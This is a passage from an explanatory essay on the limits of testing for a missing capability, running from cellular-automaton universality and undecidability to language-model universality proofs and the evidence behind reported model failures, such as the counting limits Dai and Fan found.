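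A random infinite row has probability zero of repeating forever on both sides, as Cook's starting rows do. It could still match one of them near the centre, which would be enough for a limited time, because the centre cell after 1,000 steps depends on only 2,001 initial cells. The probability that all 2,001 match a particular starting row is less than one in 10⁶⁰². Many starting rows would be useful, but too few to make random search sensible, so a billion random runs without a recognisable calculation would have been almost no evidence against universality. Cook succeeded because he knew the rule, studied how its gliders collide and designed a starting row around the collisions.

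### The pattern that was not supposed to exist

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, provides an earlier example of a mistaken claim of absence. It is played on an infinite square grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Many small patterns eventually die out, stop changing or settle into a repeating cycle. A few move, such as the five-cell glider, which travels one square diagonally every four steps.

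Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit. Martin Gardner reported this in his *Scientific American* column in October 1970, along with Conway's offer of $50 to the first person to prove or disprove it by the end of the year. The column also described possible counterexamples, such as a "gun" that keeps firing gliders. That November, a group at MIT led by Bill Gosper found such a gun. It fires a new glider every 30 steps, so the number of live cells has no upper limit.

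The gun has 36 live cells and fits in a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, which can be filled in about 10⁹⁷ ways. A million random fillings would almost certainly have missed it. Gosper's group knew what kind of object they were looking for and could build it from smaller patterns with known behaviour. People later found patterns with only ten live cells that grow forever, and showed by search that no smaller pattern does. This corrected claim of absence is much narrower than Conway's, and people could establish it because only finitely many small patterns matter.

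Guns also made Life useful for computing, because a stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. According to Wolfram Science, an outline of a proof that Life is universal existed by the 1970s, and such proofs are technically easier in two dimensions because streams can cross.

### Cases that the intended starts never use

Rule 110 has only eight cases, and a run that starts from a single black cell uses all of them within four steps. Rules with more colours have far more cases (1,000 for ten colours and a neighbourhood of three cells), and a run may use only a small fraction of them.

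Wolfram built one automaton that computes squares and another that picks out the prime numbers. His note *Random initial conditions* shows both running from random rows. Most of the cases in their rules are not used in the computations he designed the automata for, and changing these cases can change what happens from a random start. Two automata could therefore agree on every square and still behave quite differently from other starting rows.

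A tester who has run the squaring automaton only on its intended inputs does not know the whole rule, and analyzing those runs cannot supply the missing cases. Reading the rule table would supply them at once. It would not help with Rule 110, because the tester already has the whole rule and lacks only an understanding of what it can do.

### The theorem

In 2003 Nicolas Ollinger proved that intrinsic universality is undecidable for one-dimensional cellular automata. No algorithm can take any such automaton's states, neighbourhood and rule table and always determine whether the automaton is intrinsically universal. The theorem does not cover Turing universality, the looser kind that Cook proved for Rule 110. In his 2008 slides on the same problem, Ollinger points out that Turing universality has no agreed formal definition, so anyone proving a theorem about it would first have to choose one.

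The proof starts from another question already known to be undecidable. Let C be an automaton with a spreading state q, meaning that a cell turns into q whenever q is in its neighbourhood. In 1999, Jacques Mazoyer and Ivan Rapaport showed that no algorithm can determine, for every such C, whether every repeating initial configuration eventually becomes all q.

*Bulking II* gives a short version of the remaining argument. It starts with a known intrinsically universal automaton U and builds an automaton B whose cells have two layers. The top layer runs C and the bottom layer runs U. Whenever the top layer would turn into q, the whole cell becomes q, and q spreads through both layers.

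If every repeating configuration of C dies out in this way, every repeating configuration of B does too. B then cannot be universal, because a universal automaton must be able to simulate rules under which different repeating rows last forever. If instead some repeating configuration of C never produces q, it eventually enters a cycle, because a row that repeats every m cells has only finitely many possible states. With this cycle in the top layer, U can run undisturbed in the bottom layer, so B is universal.

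B is therefore universal exactly when C does not always die out. An algorithm that recognised universality could be applied to B to decide whether C always dies out, which no algorithm can do in general.

### Finding a simulation and failing to find one

If an automaton is universal, a computer can still confirm it. Ollinger notes that it is enough to show that the automaton simulates one fixed universal automaton, because that one simulates all the others. The smallest known universal automaton with nearest neighbours has four states. The computer can try every combination of block size, number of steps, shift and encoding in order, and each test takes finite time.

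Suppose the automaton being tested has black and white cells and the blocks are ten cells long. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign four different blocks to the four states. If there is no shift and at most ten steps count as one, only neighbouring blocks can affect each other, so each assignment takes 64 checks, one for every combination of three neighbouring states. An assignment that passes all 64 is a certificate that anybody can verify.

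If the automaton is not universal, the search never ends. After failing with blocks of ten cells, it goes on to eleven, then twelve, and no number of failures proves that the next size will also fail. Ollinger traces the undecidability to the size of the blocks that a universal automaton needs, which can exceed any limit that an algorithm could calculate from the automaton's rule. If an algorithm could calculate such a limit, the search could stop there, just as a limit on the number of states made it possible to certify the turnstile with a few tests.

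No method can confirm the absence of universality in every case. Suppose a program could identify every non-universal automaton and never made a mistake. We could then run it alongside the search for a simulation. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide universality, which contradicts the theorem. In computability theory, this means that the set of universal automata is recursively enumerable but its complement is not.

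*Bulking II* also concludes that for every non-universal automaton, there is a more powerful non-universal one that can simulate it but that it cannot simulate. There is therefore no most powerful non-universal automaton. If there were, an investigator could confirm that a given automaton is not universal by showing that the most powerful one can simulate it.

### What undecidability does not rule out

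Undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many cases, so it does not prevent anyone from knowing whether a particular rule is universal. For the 256 elementary automata, an algorithm certainly exists, because a list of 256 correct answers would do. The difficulty is finding those answers, which mathematicians can work on one rule at a time. Ollinger listed the intrinsic universality of Rule 110 as an open problem in 2009, because Cook's gliders and collisions are not sufficient to prove it, although Wolfram had claimed that they were. An ordinary proof may still be found.

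For some rules, we can easily prove the absence of intrinsic universality without any test runs. Under Rule 90, every row has a predecessor. You can find one by choosing any colours for two adjacent cells and using the exclusive-or formula to work out the others one by one. *Bulking II* proves that any automaton that such a rule can simulate has the same property. An intrinsically universal automaton would have to simulate the rule that turns every cell white in one step. Under that rule, a row containing a black cell has no predecessor, so Rule 90 is not intrinsically universal. The same argument works for the shift, Rule 170.

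An algorithm can also check whether any given one-dimensional rule has this property, so it can automatically certify absence for infinitely many rules. The theorem excludes only a method that works for all rules.

Goles, Meunier and colleagues (2009), in *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata*, developed a tool for less obvious cases. Communication complexity measures how many bits two people must exchange to work out a later result when one knows the left half of the initial cells and the other knows the right half. For the centre cell of Rule 90 after 1,024 steps, one bit is enough, since the result depends on one cell from each half. A universal automaton must simulate rules that require much more communication, so a rule for which a few bits always suffice cannot be universal. Goles and colleagues used this method to rule out intrinsic universality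 for several classes of automata and many elementary rules.

Even when a property is undecidable, it can be possible to be almost certain about most cases. In *How Common Can Be Universality for Cellular Automata?*, Theyssier studies "captive" automata, in which a cell can only take a state already present in its neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is large enough, the share of these automata that are intrinsically universal approaches 100% as the number of states grows, so guessing that a randomly chosen one with many states is universal will almost always be right. Theyssier also proves that no algorithm can decide universality for all captive automata. A certificate that bounds the probability of error does not need such an algorithm, but it needs a reason to think that the case at hand is like a random one.

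The theorem has a consequence for individual rules, which Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) explain in *More Really is Different* for a related problem in physics, following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any fixed set of axioms from which a computer can derive proofs, all of them correct, some non-universal automaton has no proof of its non-universality. If every non-universal automaton had such a proof, a computer could find it by searching through all possible proofs. That would be a method for confirming non-universality in every case, which cannot exist. Stronger axioms might provide the missing proof. Nothing in this argument suggests that a particular rule of interest lacks one.

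### Programs, starting rows and untried cases

Rice's theorem is the corresponding result for computer programs. As Gu and colleagues state it for Turing machines, every non-trivial question about a machine's black-box behaviour (the relation between its inputs and outputs) is undecidable. A question is trivial if the answer is the same for all machines. For example, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine squares its input, though Gu and colleagues add that it may well be possible to find out for a specific machine. A programmer can usually prove that a ten-line squaring program works.

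Questions about a single fixed rule can also be undecidable if they cover infinitely many initial configurations. Ollinger's example is the pattern problem, which is to decide whether a given pattern will ever appear from a given initial configuration that has a finite description. For Rule 110, no algorithm can do this correctly for every such configuration and every pattern. Bennett points out that this differs from chaos, because the difficulty remains even if you know every cell of the initial configuration exactly.

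These theorems are not about a shortage of tests. The algorithm has the full rule table in Ollinger's theorem and the full program in Rice's, and it has unlimited time in both. A tester who has watched an automaton from a thousand starts and seen nothing interesting has a simpler problem, because the next start may be different. This problem would remain even if every question about the automaton were decidable. Similarly, a tester who sees only the buttons of a combination lock has to try the codes, even though someone who can examine the mechanism can answer any question about the lock.

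## How language models differ from cellular automata

The comparison between prompts and initial configurations suggests a short argument:

1. A prompt is to a language model what an initial configuration is to a cellular automaton.
2. No finite number of runs can show that a cellular automaton is not universal.
3. Therefore, no finite number of prompts can show that a language model lacks a capability.

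Premise 2 is true of a tester who only watches runs. Even if every run so far has looked like Rule 90, the automaton could have extra colours, and follow Rule 90 on black and white cells and a universal rule on the extra colours. But a tester who knows that the automaton is elementary can read its whole rule off one run that includes all eight three-cell neighbourhoods. If the rule is Rule 90, there is a proof that it is not intrinsically universal. The finite evidence is enough because the tester also knows what kind of automaton produced it.

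Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because a capability such as four-digit multiplication is much narrower than universality. A pocket calculator can multiply four-digit numbers without being universal. The obvious way to connect the two is to add the premise that language models are themselves universal. If they are, then for any computation, including multiplication, some starting text will make a model carry it out, and no list of failures can show that the model lacks the capability.

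### Text as memory

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) gives the strongest support for that claim. A language model on its own can't be universal, because it reads a limited amount of text, and universality needs memory that can grow without limit. The paper's setup therefore keeps a string of any length outside the model. Software gives the model the start of the string, adds the model's output to the end, moves one place along and repeats.

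The model must also be able to add more than one symbol per step. Otherwise the string loses one symbol at the front for each one it gains at the end, so its length never changes. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proves that a limit of one symbol per step rules out universality. In the paper's "extended" decoding, the model writes one or more symbols and then a halt token, which the software discards.

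This procedure closely matches a Lag system, a simple model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, uses a fixed list of rules to choose what to add to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Suppose it reads two symbols and adds 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. Starting from 011, it reads 01, adds 1 and deletes the 0, which leaves 111. The next strings are 110, 100 and 001.

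A Lag system that reads two symbols at a time closely resembles a cellular automaton. One pass through the string replaces each symbol based on its own value and that of its right-hand neighbour. The main differences are that the symbols change one after another and that the ends of the string join to form a ring. The resemblance is strongest when a language model reads only two symbols at a time, which is a very unusual way to use one.

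### 1,857 prompts that prove universality

Lewandowski and colleagues started with a known universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two tape symbols, and translated it into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Every rule reads two symbols. Fourteen of the rules write two symbols, which lets the string grow, and the rest write one. The 2024 version needed 2,027 rules.

They then looked for a system prompt, a fixed text that comes before every input, that would make one of Meta's Llama 4 models carry out all the rules. The prompt contains the complete list of rules, which takes at least 11,000 tokens because each symbol is written as two tokens. An automated search revised the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model still got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, greedy decoding and fixed random seeds, the model gave the right output for all 1,857 pairs of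 symbols. The researchers had earlier done the same with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They repeated the test on Llama 4 because that version of Gemini is no longer available for others to check, while anyone can download Llama 4's weights.

These 1,857 prompts certify a claim about infinitely many inputs. A simpler case shows how. Suppose a program has a model add two long numbers by showing it two digits and a carry at each step. There are only 200 combinations (10 × 10 × 2). If the model gets all of them right, and always gives the same output for the same prompt, then the program and the model together can add numbers of any length. The proof for the Lag system works the same way. If the string is correct before a step, it is still correct afterward, because the model can only have seen one of the 1,857 tested pairs.

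A failed search would have shown much less. Whenever Llama 4 got a rule wrong, the researchers changed the prompt and tried again. If they had given up, they would have learned only that they had not found a working system prompt.

By the same reasoning, an evaluator could certify that a very restricted product lacks a capability. If the software around a model can only ever send it one of 1,857 prompts, the evaluator can test them all. This is Dijkstra's exception for functions with finitely many inputs, and it no longer applies once users can type what they like.

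The construction also shows a problem with premise 1. The string outside the model corresponds to the automaton's initial configuration, and the system prompt corresponds to the automaton's rule, because it tells the model what to do with each pair. An ordinary prompt contains both instructions and data, so changing it may be more like switching to a different automaton than starting the same one from a different initial configuration.

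### Networks that nobody had trained

The more surprising experiment used networks with random weights. An untrained network can't follow a system prompt, so Lewandowski and colleagues trained a codebook instead. One small network, the encoder, turned each symbol of the Lag system into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, turned such lists back into symbols. The network under test kept its random weights while training changed the codes, until it responded to each of the 1,857 pairs of codes with the code for the right answer.

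The new experiment covered three types of network, with 30 random sets of weights for each. Networks that were too small failed. With codes of 64 numbers, every run succeeded within the limit of 20,000 training steps, and some needed only about 1,000. In 2024, Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal already, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They called the conjecture extreme and could not prove it. The new experiment supports it in a limited sense for small networks.

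However, the codebook may contain most of the relevant information. Each of the 1,857 rules specifies one of about 250 outputs, so together they take less than 15,000 bits. The codebook has roughly 250 codes of 64 numbers each, or about 16,000 numbers, which is more than enough to store every rule. The random network still contributes, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and only the network combines two of them. But it would be odd to say that the network contained the rules before anyone trained the codebook.

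### The conditional that would not work

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows how hard it can be to find the prompts. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM model to an external memory. A simple program fetched a prompt from the memory, sent it to the model and stored the values the model returned. He first simulated Rule 110, but switched to a 15-state Turing machine because Cook's construction needs an endless repeating starting row. The machine's 15 states and two tape symbols give 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, so 29 prompts were enough to check the whole simulation.

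Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as brittle, and some of the other models he tried did not work at all. Conditionals were the biggest challenge. He never got reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, else something else", so his working prompts use a logically equivalent form that sets a default result and then gives a single "if" that replaces it.

Schuurmans had proved that the model and its memory could together carry out any computation, which includes every if-then-else. Yet an expert who tried hard could not get the model to evaluate one reliably by asking directly. Someone who wanted an answer in one step would reasonably say that the model could not do it. Universality doesn't contradict this, because it only guarantees that the model can get the answer by simulating a Turing machine, which may take an enormous number of steps.

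### Blaming the prompt

Lewandowski and colleagues draw a conclusion close to statement 3. They note that many published claims that language models cannot plan, reason logically or correct their own mistakes rest on failed tests. They argue that, because the models are universal, such failures do not reveal a computational limit, and that a failure to bring out some behaviour "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering".

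They suggest asking instead about programmability, which is how easily a user can find a prompt that produces a desired behaviour. A trained model is far more programmable than an untrained one for anyone who understands natural language. In *Language Models and Computation*, a talk on the same research, Schuurmans (2025) similarly says that combining formal and informal computation in one model does not change what is computable, but provides new ways of eliciting what people want.

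Programmability is close to the budgeted definition of a capability, which depends on how likely a user with stated skills and resources is to succeed. An evaluator can therefore accept the universality proofs and still claim that a model lacks a capability in the budgeted sense, meaning that such users are unlikely to find a working prompt. A large, well-designed search that failed would be evidence for this claim.

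### Objections to the universality argument

One objection is that the unlimited memory lies outside the model. In the Llama 4 experiment, the model repeats the same small job while other software stores the string, moves along it and selects the model's next input. Lewandowski and colleagues could fairly reply that a laptop also has finite memory and people still call it a general-purpose computer. Many products also already surround a model with software that stores text. But the universal system is then the model plus a loop. If an evaluator tested the model in an ordinary chat window, the universality of that larger system gives little evidence about whether one more chat prompt would have worked.

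A universal computer also lacks facts that nobody has given it. No amount of computation will reveal who won an election held after a model's training ended. Some prompt will produce the winner's name, but that prompt contains the name or a document from which the model can find it. This objection is weak for tasks like multiplication, where a short method covers every case, but much stronger for tasks where nobody can write the method down. A doctor who recognises a rare disease on an X-ray may be unable to state the rule, and a prompt that made a model recognise the disease by computation alone would have to include what the doctor has learned.

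Cost is a third difficulty. In the 2024 construction by Schuurmans and colleagues, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right on a string of n symbols takes

n(n − 1)² + 3n

decoding steps, or 4n instead of 3n at the end of when the string has to grow. With 100 symbols this is 980,400 steps, which would take more than a day at ten steps a second. The move is slow because each new symbol depends on its right-hand neighbour, so information spreads to the left and has to go nearly all the way round to reach the next place on the right.

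This construction was meant to be easy to prove correct, so its slowness is not strong evidence that other routes are slow. Cook's translation for Rule 110 was also very slow until Neary and Woods improved it. A model that follows written instructions for long multiplication needs perhaps a few hundred tokens, but people write such instructions by drawing on their knowledge of multiplication and testing them on the model. The universality proof guarantees that some route exists but gives no reason to expect a fast one, and Lewandowski and colleagues say that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice.

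The most serious objection is that universality applies to too many systems. If small networks with random weights qualify, universality can't explain why one model writes working software and another writes nonsense. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that, with extended decoding, even a suitable 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is only a table that predicts the next token from the previous three. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2024) shows that even linear predictors, which are among the simplest possible models, can approximate any efficiently computable function when trained on data that spell out the intermediate steps.

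Taken literally, the argument implies that every universal system has the capabilities of the best model in the world, because someone could write that model's weights into the string and have a random network simulate it. A model with 100 billion eight-bit weights needs a string of at least 800 billion symbols if each symbol holds one bit. By the formula above, moving the simulated head one place to the right would take about 5 × 10³⁵ steps, or more than 10²² years at a million steps a second. Nobody would say that the random network had the stronger model's capabilities, since they all came from the string.

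### A finite question that can still be too hard

A context window of fixed length allows only finitely many prompts. Under greedy decoding, one could in principle try them all to see whether any makes the model succeed, so the question is decidable and the undecidability theorems do not apply to it. The remaining question is whether someone with the weights could find the answer faster.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines a version of this question. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, and an encoder is a transformer that takes a whole text as input and outputs a classification, such as whether an email is spam. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether any input makes a given encoder output a particular classification. If no input does, the encoder lacks that behaviour.

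When inputs can be of unlimited length, no algorithm can always determine whether an encoder accepts any input. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into an encoder. The puzzle is to determine whether some staircase-shaped area can be filled with square tiles, given the first and last tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The encoder accepts a list of tiles only if it describes a valid solution. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an encoder accepts anything would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, which no algorithm can do. The result still holds if the encoder's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input.

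With a limit of n tokens on the input, the problem becomes decidable but NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in it. Nobody knows a fast method that solves all cases of any of them. Here the proposed solution is an input, and checking it means running the encoder once. (If the limit is given in binary digits, so that a short question can ask about a gigantic window, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a much harder class.)

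The theorem suggests that the absence of a behaviour is harder to certify than its presence. An input that produces the behaviour is a short certificate of presence. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no general system of short certificates for the answer "no". If they are right, no system can provide a short certificate of absence for every encoder that never returns the verdict. Like the theorems about cellular automata, this result applies to a whole class. A particular model might well have a short proof of absence, for instance if its weights always rank some other token above the one in question.

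Fixed-width arithmetic, which gives every number a set number of bits, also makes the problem decidable. Sälzer and colleagues proved this for encoders whose signals for token positions repeat at regular intervals. If such an encoder accepts any input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, because cutting certain stretches from a longer input doesn't change the encoder's output. An algorithm can therefore stop searching at that length. Ollinger's theorem rules out such a limit for cellular automata.

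The known limit may be far too large to help. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) uses a different definition, in which a position can be restricted to looking at earlier ones, as in ordinary text generation. It shows that a transformer whose size grows moderately with N can count to 2^(2^N), a 309-digit number when N = 10. The shortest input that such a transformer accepts can have a comparable, doubly exponential length. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always tell in less than doubly exponential time whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input. A context window rules out these extreme cases because inputs that long do not fit in it.

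Similarly, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) found that satisfiability is undecidable in general for state-space models, an alternative to transformers, but decidable under two restrictions that often apply in practice. Finite precision can also help prove that a model lacks a capability. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finite precision limits a transformer to functions that very shallow circuits can compute, even if the transformer writes a small number of intermediate steps.

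It is unclear how far these results apply to real chatbots. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their hardness proofs use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, and that the usual form might behave differently. The encoders that make the problem hard are also built to encode puzzles, while developers train real models on text. The results do justify the modest conclusion that having the weights and a finite list of prompts does not make it easy to show that none of the prompts work.

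### A rule that reads the whole prompt

Rule 110 has eight cases, and a tester can see them all within four steps. A language model's next token can depend on everything in its context window, so its rule has as many cases as there are prompts, and a tester will see only a tiny fraction of them. In this respect, a tester learns less from failed runs of a language model than from failed runs of an automaton.

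A few hundred billion weights determine a language model's outputs for every possible prompt, and the number of possible prompts has tens of thousands of digits. Most tables of that size have no description nearly so short, so the model's rule is far from an arbitrary table, and its responses to different prompts must be related. Training also selects weights that work on text the model has not seen, which requires the model to treat many prompts alike. Perlis hoped for the same in ordinary programs. But an evaluator can't infer from this which prompts the model treats alike, and even a developer who knows every weight may not know.

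Unlike an automaton, a language model can sample its tokens at random, in which case a single failed run rules out even less. But sampling also undermines the universality proofs, which require every step to be correct. If each decoding step had a one-in-a-million chance of error, the 980,400 steps needed to move the Turing machine's head once would include at least one error more than 60% of the time.

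### Why a plain request is a good first guess

The most important difference for an evaluator is that training connects people's requests with the model's behavior. A random starting row for a cellular automaton contains no information about which computation the tester wants. The prompt "multiply 4837 by 2964" is a much better guess at an input that will make a language model multiply, because its training text contains many multiplication problems followed by their answers, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

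How much an evaluator learns from one failure depends on how likely the prompt was to work if the model had the capability. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has a capability or lacks it, and that a model without it always fails. If a plain request would work 80% of the time for a model with the capability, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If the request would work only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%. With a random starting row of Rule 110, the chance of success is negligible, so one failure leaves the probability at practically 50%.

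Finding out which figure applies is difficult. Counting how many of a model's known capabilities a plain request brings out would probably give too high a figure, because known capabilities are disproportionately the ones that are easy to bring out. The figure will also vary between tasks. It should be high for tasks that people often request in writing, and low for tasks that the model has learned to refuse or that rarely appear in text as requests. Natural wording also isn't always best. Schuurmans found that terse strings of symbols, which are awkward for people to read, seemed essential for getting correct results from Flan-U-PaLM.

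Lewandowski and colleagues argue that further training makes models more programmable by moving the work of prompt engineering away from the user. In their view, models that reason at length before answering are in effect searching for better prompts. If so, their explanation that models fail because of bad prompts becomes less convincing as models improve. A bad prompt was a likely reason for GPT-3 to fail, but it is less likely to explain the failure of a model that can rephrase the problem, try several methods and check its work before answering.

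## Reported failures that better prompts overturned, and failures that stood

Lists of things that language models cannot do have been appearing since at least 2020, and many of the entries now look wrong. But people often call a claim refuted when a newer model succeeds at the task. If GPT-3 failed at a task that a 2026 model does easily, the claim about GPT-3 may still be true, because only a success by GPT-3 would refute it.

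To refute a claim, a success must also meet the claim's conditions. If the claim is that a model cannot multiply without a calculator, multiplying with one does not refute it. Nor does one correct random sample in a thousand refute a claim that the model fails under greedy decoding. So for each old claim, it helps to ask whether the prompt, the sampling, the tools or the model changed before the success.

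### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes his foot had, and it answered two. Answers like this made it seem that GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense. A LessWrong forum user, rictic, then claimed that it often could if the prompt told it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that had actually happened.

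Davis (2022) suspected that with this prompt GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He wrote a new prompt that also allowed the reply "I don't know", added three examples, and asked 25 questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to some odd but meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It gave definite answers to seven questions and got five right. Davis thought it was doing better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

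The first prompt refuted the claim that GPT-3 never flags nonsense. It did not show that GPT-3 could reliably tell nonsense from a strange question, and nobody would have noticed this without testing strange questions that make sense. Successful prompts need this kind of check as much as failed ones do. Davis's result is also a failure on a very small set of prompts. By June 2022 OpenAI was offering several models under the name GPT-3, so tests described as using "the same model" may have used different ones.

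### Scores that rose, and why

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that the model scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and that none of several phrasings had helped much. Two years later, Google's much larger PaLM scored above chance. This counted against the view that models of this type could never do the task, but it didn't change the evidence about GPT-3 itself.

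A cleaner reversal came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that researchers wrote to be hard for language models. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun, Scales and colleagues, 2022) examined 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code, beat the human average on five of them when the examples in its prompt showed only answers. When the examples also showed the reasoning, Codex beat the human average on 17 with the same weights, and its average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.9%. Any claim that Codex could not reach the human average was therefore false for at least 12 tasks.

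These models are old, and their scores are not a guide to how current ones perform. The change that worked is still informative, because several of the tasks, such as following objects through a series of swaps, must be done in steps, and the first prompt left no room to write the steps down.

### What language models can never do

In his April 2024 essay *What can LLMs never do?*, published on his site Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could discuss quantum mechanics but could not fill in a small crossword, solve a sudoku or play Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. They still failed when he put spaces between the letters, in case tokenization was hiding them, and when he gave the models their earlier guesses to work from.

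Krishnan then fine-tuned a GPT model on cellular automata with rows of 32 cells. It learned Rules 28, 90 and 110, but only when the training examples contained binary digits and no words. It failed on rows of 64 or 96 cells, so it had probably not learned the rules in a form that works for any width. It never learned the Game of Life, even on an 8 × 8 grid, and neither did some small transformers that he trained from scratch. He blamed "goal drift", his term for a model losing track of what it should attend to as it produces one token at a time.

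The essay already contains a counterexample. Someone called Lewis had got Claude Opus to run an elementary automaton for several generations, and Krishnan later confirmed in a comment that Opus had done it by step-by-step reasoning, without running a program. Krishnan had included Opus among the models he found inadequate, so this result refutes a claim that Opus could not run such an automaton. He gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often Opus would have succeeded.

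Newly trained networks refuted Krishnan's broader suggestion that even specially trained transformers can't play the Game of Life. Three months after his essay, someone described a transformer with a single attention layer that had learned Life, and a reader pointed him to it. Berkovich and Buehler's LifeGPT, which rarely made a mistake in a single step, is similar evidence. These results don't show that Krishnan's own networks would have learned Life with longer training, but something in his training set-up was probably at fault.

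Ten months after the essay, another reader commented that DeepSeek R1 could run Life in an ordinary chat, but gave no data. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so even if the reader is right, R1's success counts against the "never" in the essay's title but not against any statement about the models of April 2024. The essay's conclusion is about language models "as they are today", which is much easier to defend. Krishnan also pointed out that a model could write a program to run Life, and he thought this was what mattered in practice. That would only show what the model can do with a computer attached.

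The essay also describes the programmer Victor Taelin's claim that GPTs would never solve his "A::B problem", a puzzle in which four kinds of token swap places or cancel out according to fixed rules. He offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong, and someone won the money within a day. Taelin's theory was that the rigidity of attention prevents a model from solving problems unlike those in its training data. The theory sounded plausible, but it did not predict which prompts would fail.

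### Counting past fifty

Not every simple failure goes away this easily. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 language models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. They tested each length once in ascending order and marked each answer as exactly right or wrong. They then looked for the cut c that best divides the record into two parts, with a success rate above one half up to c and below one half after it:

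maximise Σ_{n ≤ c} ln Pr(xₙ | p₁) + Σ_{n > c} ln Pr(xₙ | p₂), with p₁ > ½ > p₂

Here xₙ is 1 if the model counted n items correctly and 0 otherwise. Dai and Fan call c the model's counting capacity. An advantage of this definition is that an isolated error at a short length hardly changes c.

The tests went up to 3,000 items, and in every measurement that gave a clear boundary, the model lost count long before that. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and its counting then broke down over a narrow range. The median has risen with each release year, but only by a factor of 1.6 overall, while the typical context window grew about eightyfold.

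An evaluator should first suspect the prompt, and Dai and Fan tested several ways it could be at fault. Changing the repeated symbol or the separator affected how far models could count. One leading model counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. But across 16 models and 11 such encodings, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of counting capacity, and the encoding for 6%. Asking for the answer in words, as separate digits or as the last digit alone did not move the limit in any consistent direction. They found no instruction that raised the limit above its level with the plain question.

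Written reasoning did not help either. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Individual models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan propose that a model can use notes only if it can tie each note to a place in the text. In a string of identical items, "I have reached 40" does not identify which item was the fortieth. They also tested models on following four objects through a written history of swaps, where the notes do have something to refer to. On that task, reasoning increased the length that models could handle in 12 out of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6.

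This explanation is much better than a list of wrong answers because it predicts where reasoning should and should not help. Dai and Fan also looked inside six open-weight models. A simple linear readout could recover the count from the early layers, and beyond the limit the readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly. At the last layer, the readout fell as the count rose. So some information about the length survives but does not reach the answer. I would be cautious about the causal explanation, as Dai and Fan are, because several of their interventions worked in only three of the six models.

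An earlier version of Dai and Fan's paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, appeared in May 2026, covered 126 model variants and concluded that all language models are incapable of basic counting. It also reported that a second task interferes with counting because both draw on the same limited resource. The counting limit held up under closer examination, but when Dai and Fan later repeated the interference experiments five times per condition, only one kind of second task per model lowered counting capacity beyond the controls. One task that had seemed to lower it by 36% and 28% in single runs did not do so in the repeats.

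The limit also holds only for models without tools, since a one-line program can count the items for any user who can run code. Numbering the items in the prompt would also work, but then the prompt contains the answer.

Newer evidence from images fits the same pattern. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) asked vision models to count dots in images and measured the range over which they stay about 80% accurate. For Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this range ended at about 150 dots, beyond which they under-counted. For the small Qwen3-VL-8B, it ended at six. When Qwen had to put a tag on each object first, the count it gave matched the number of tags it had placed 95% of the time, but for every 100 objects it missed about 47 and added about 45 tags where there was nothing. It could count its tags but could not reliably place them on the objects. This result comes from one small model, and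 from images rather than text, but it is what one would expect from Dai and Fan's explanation.

### Languages that nobody has seen

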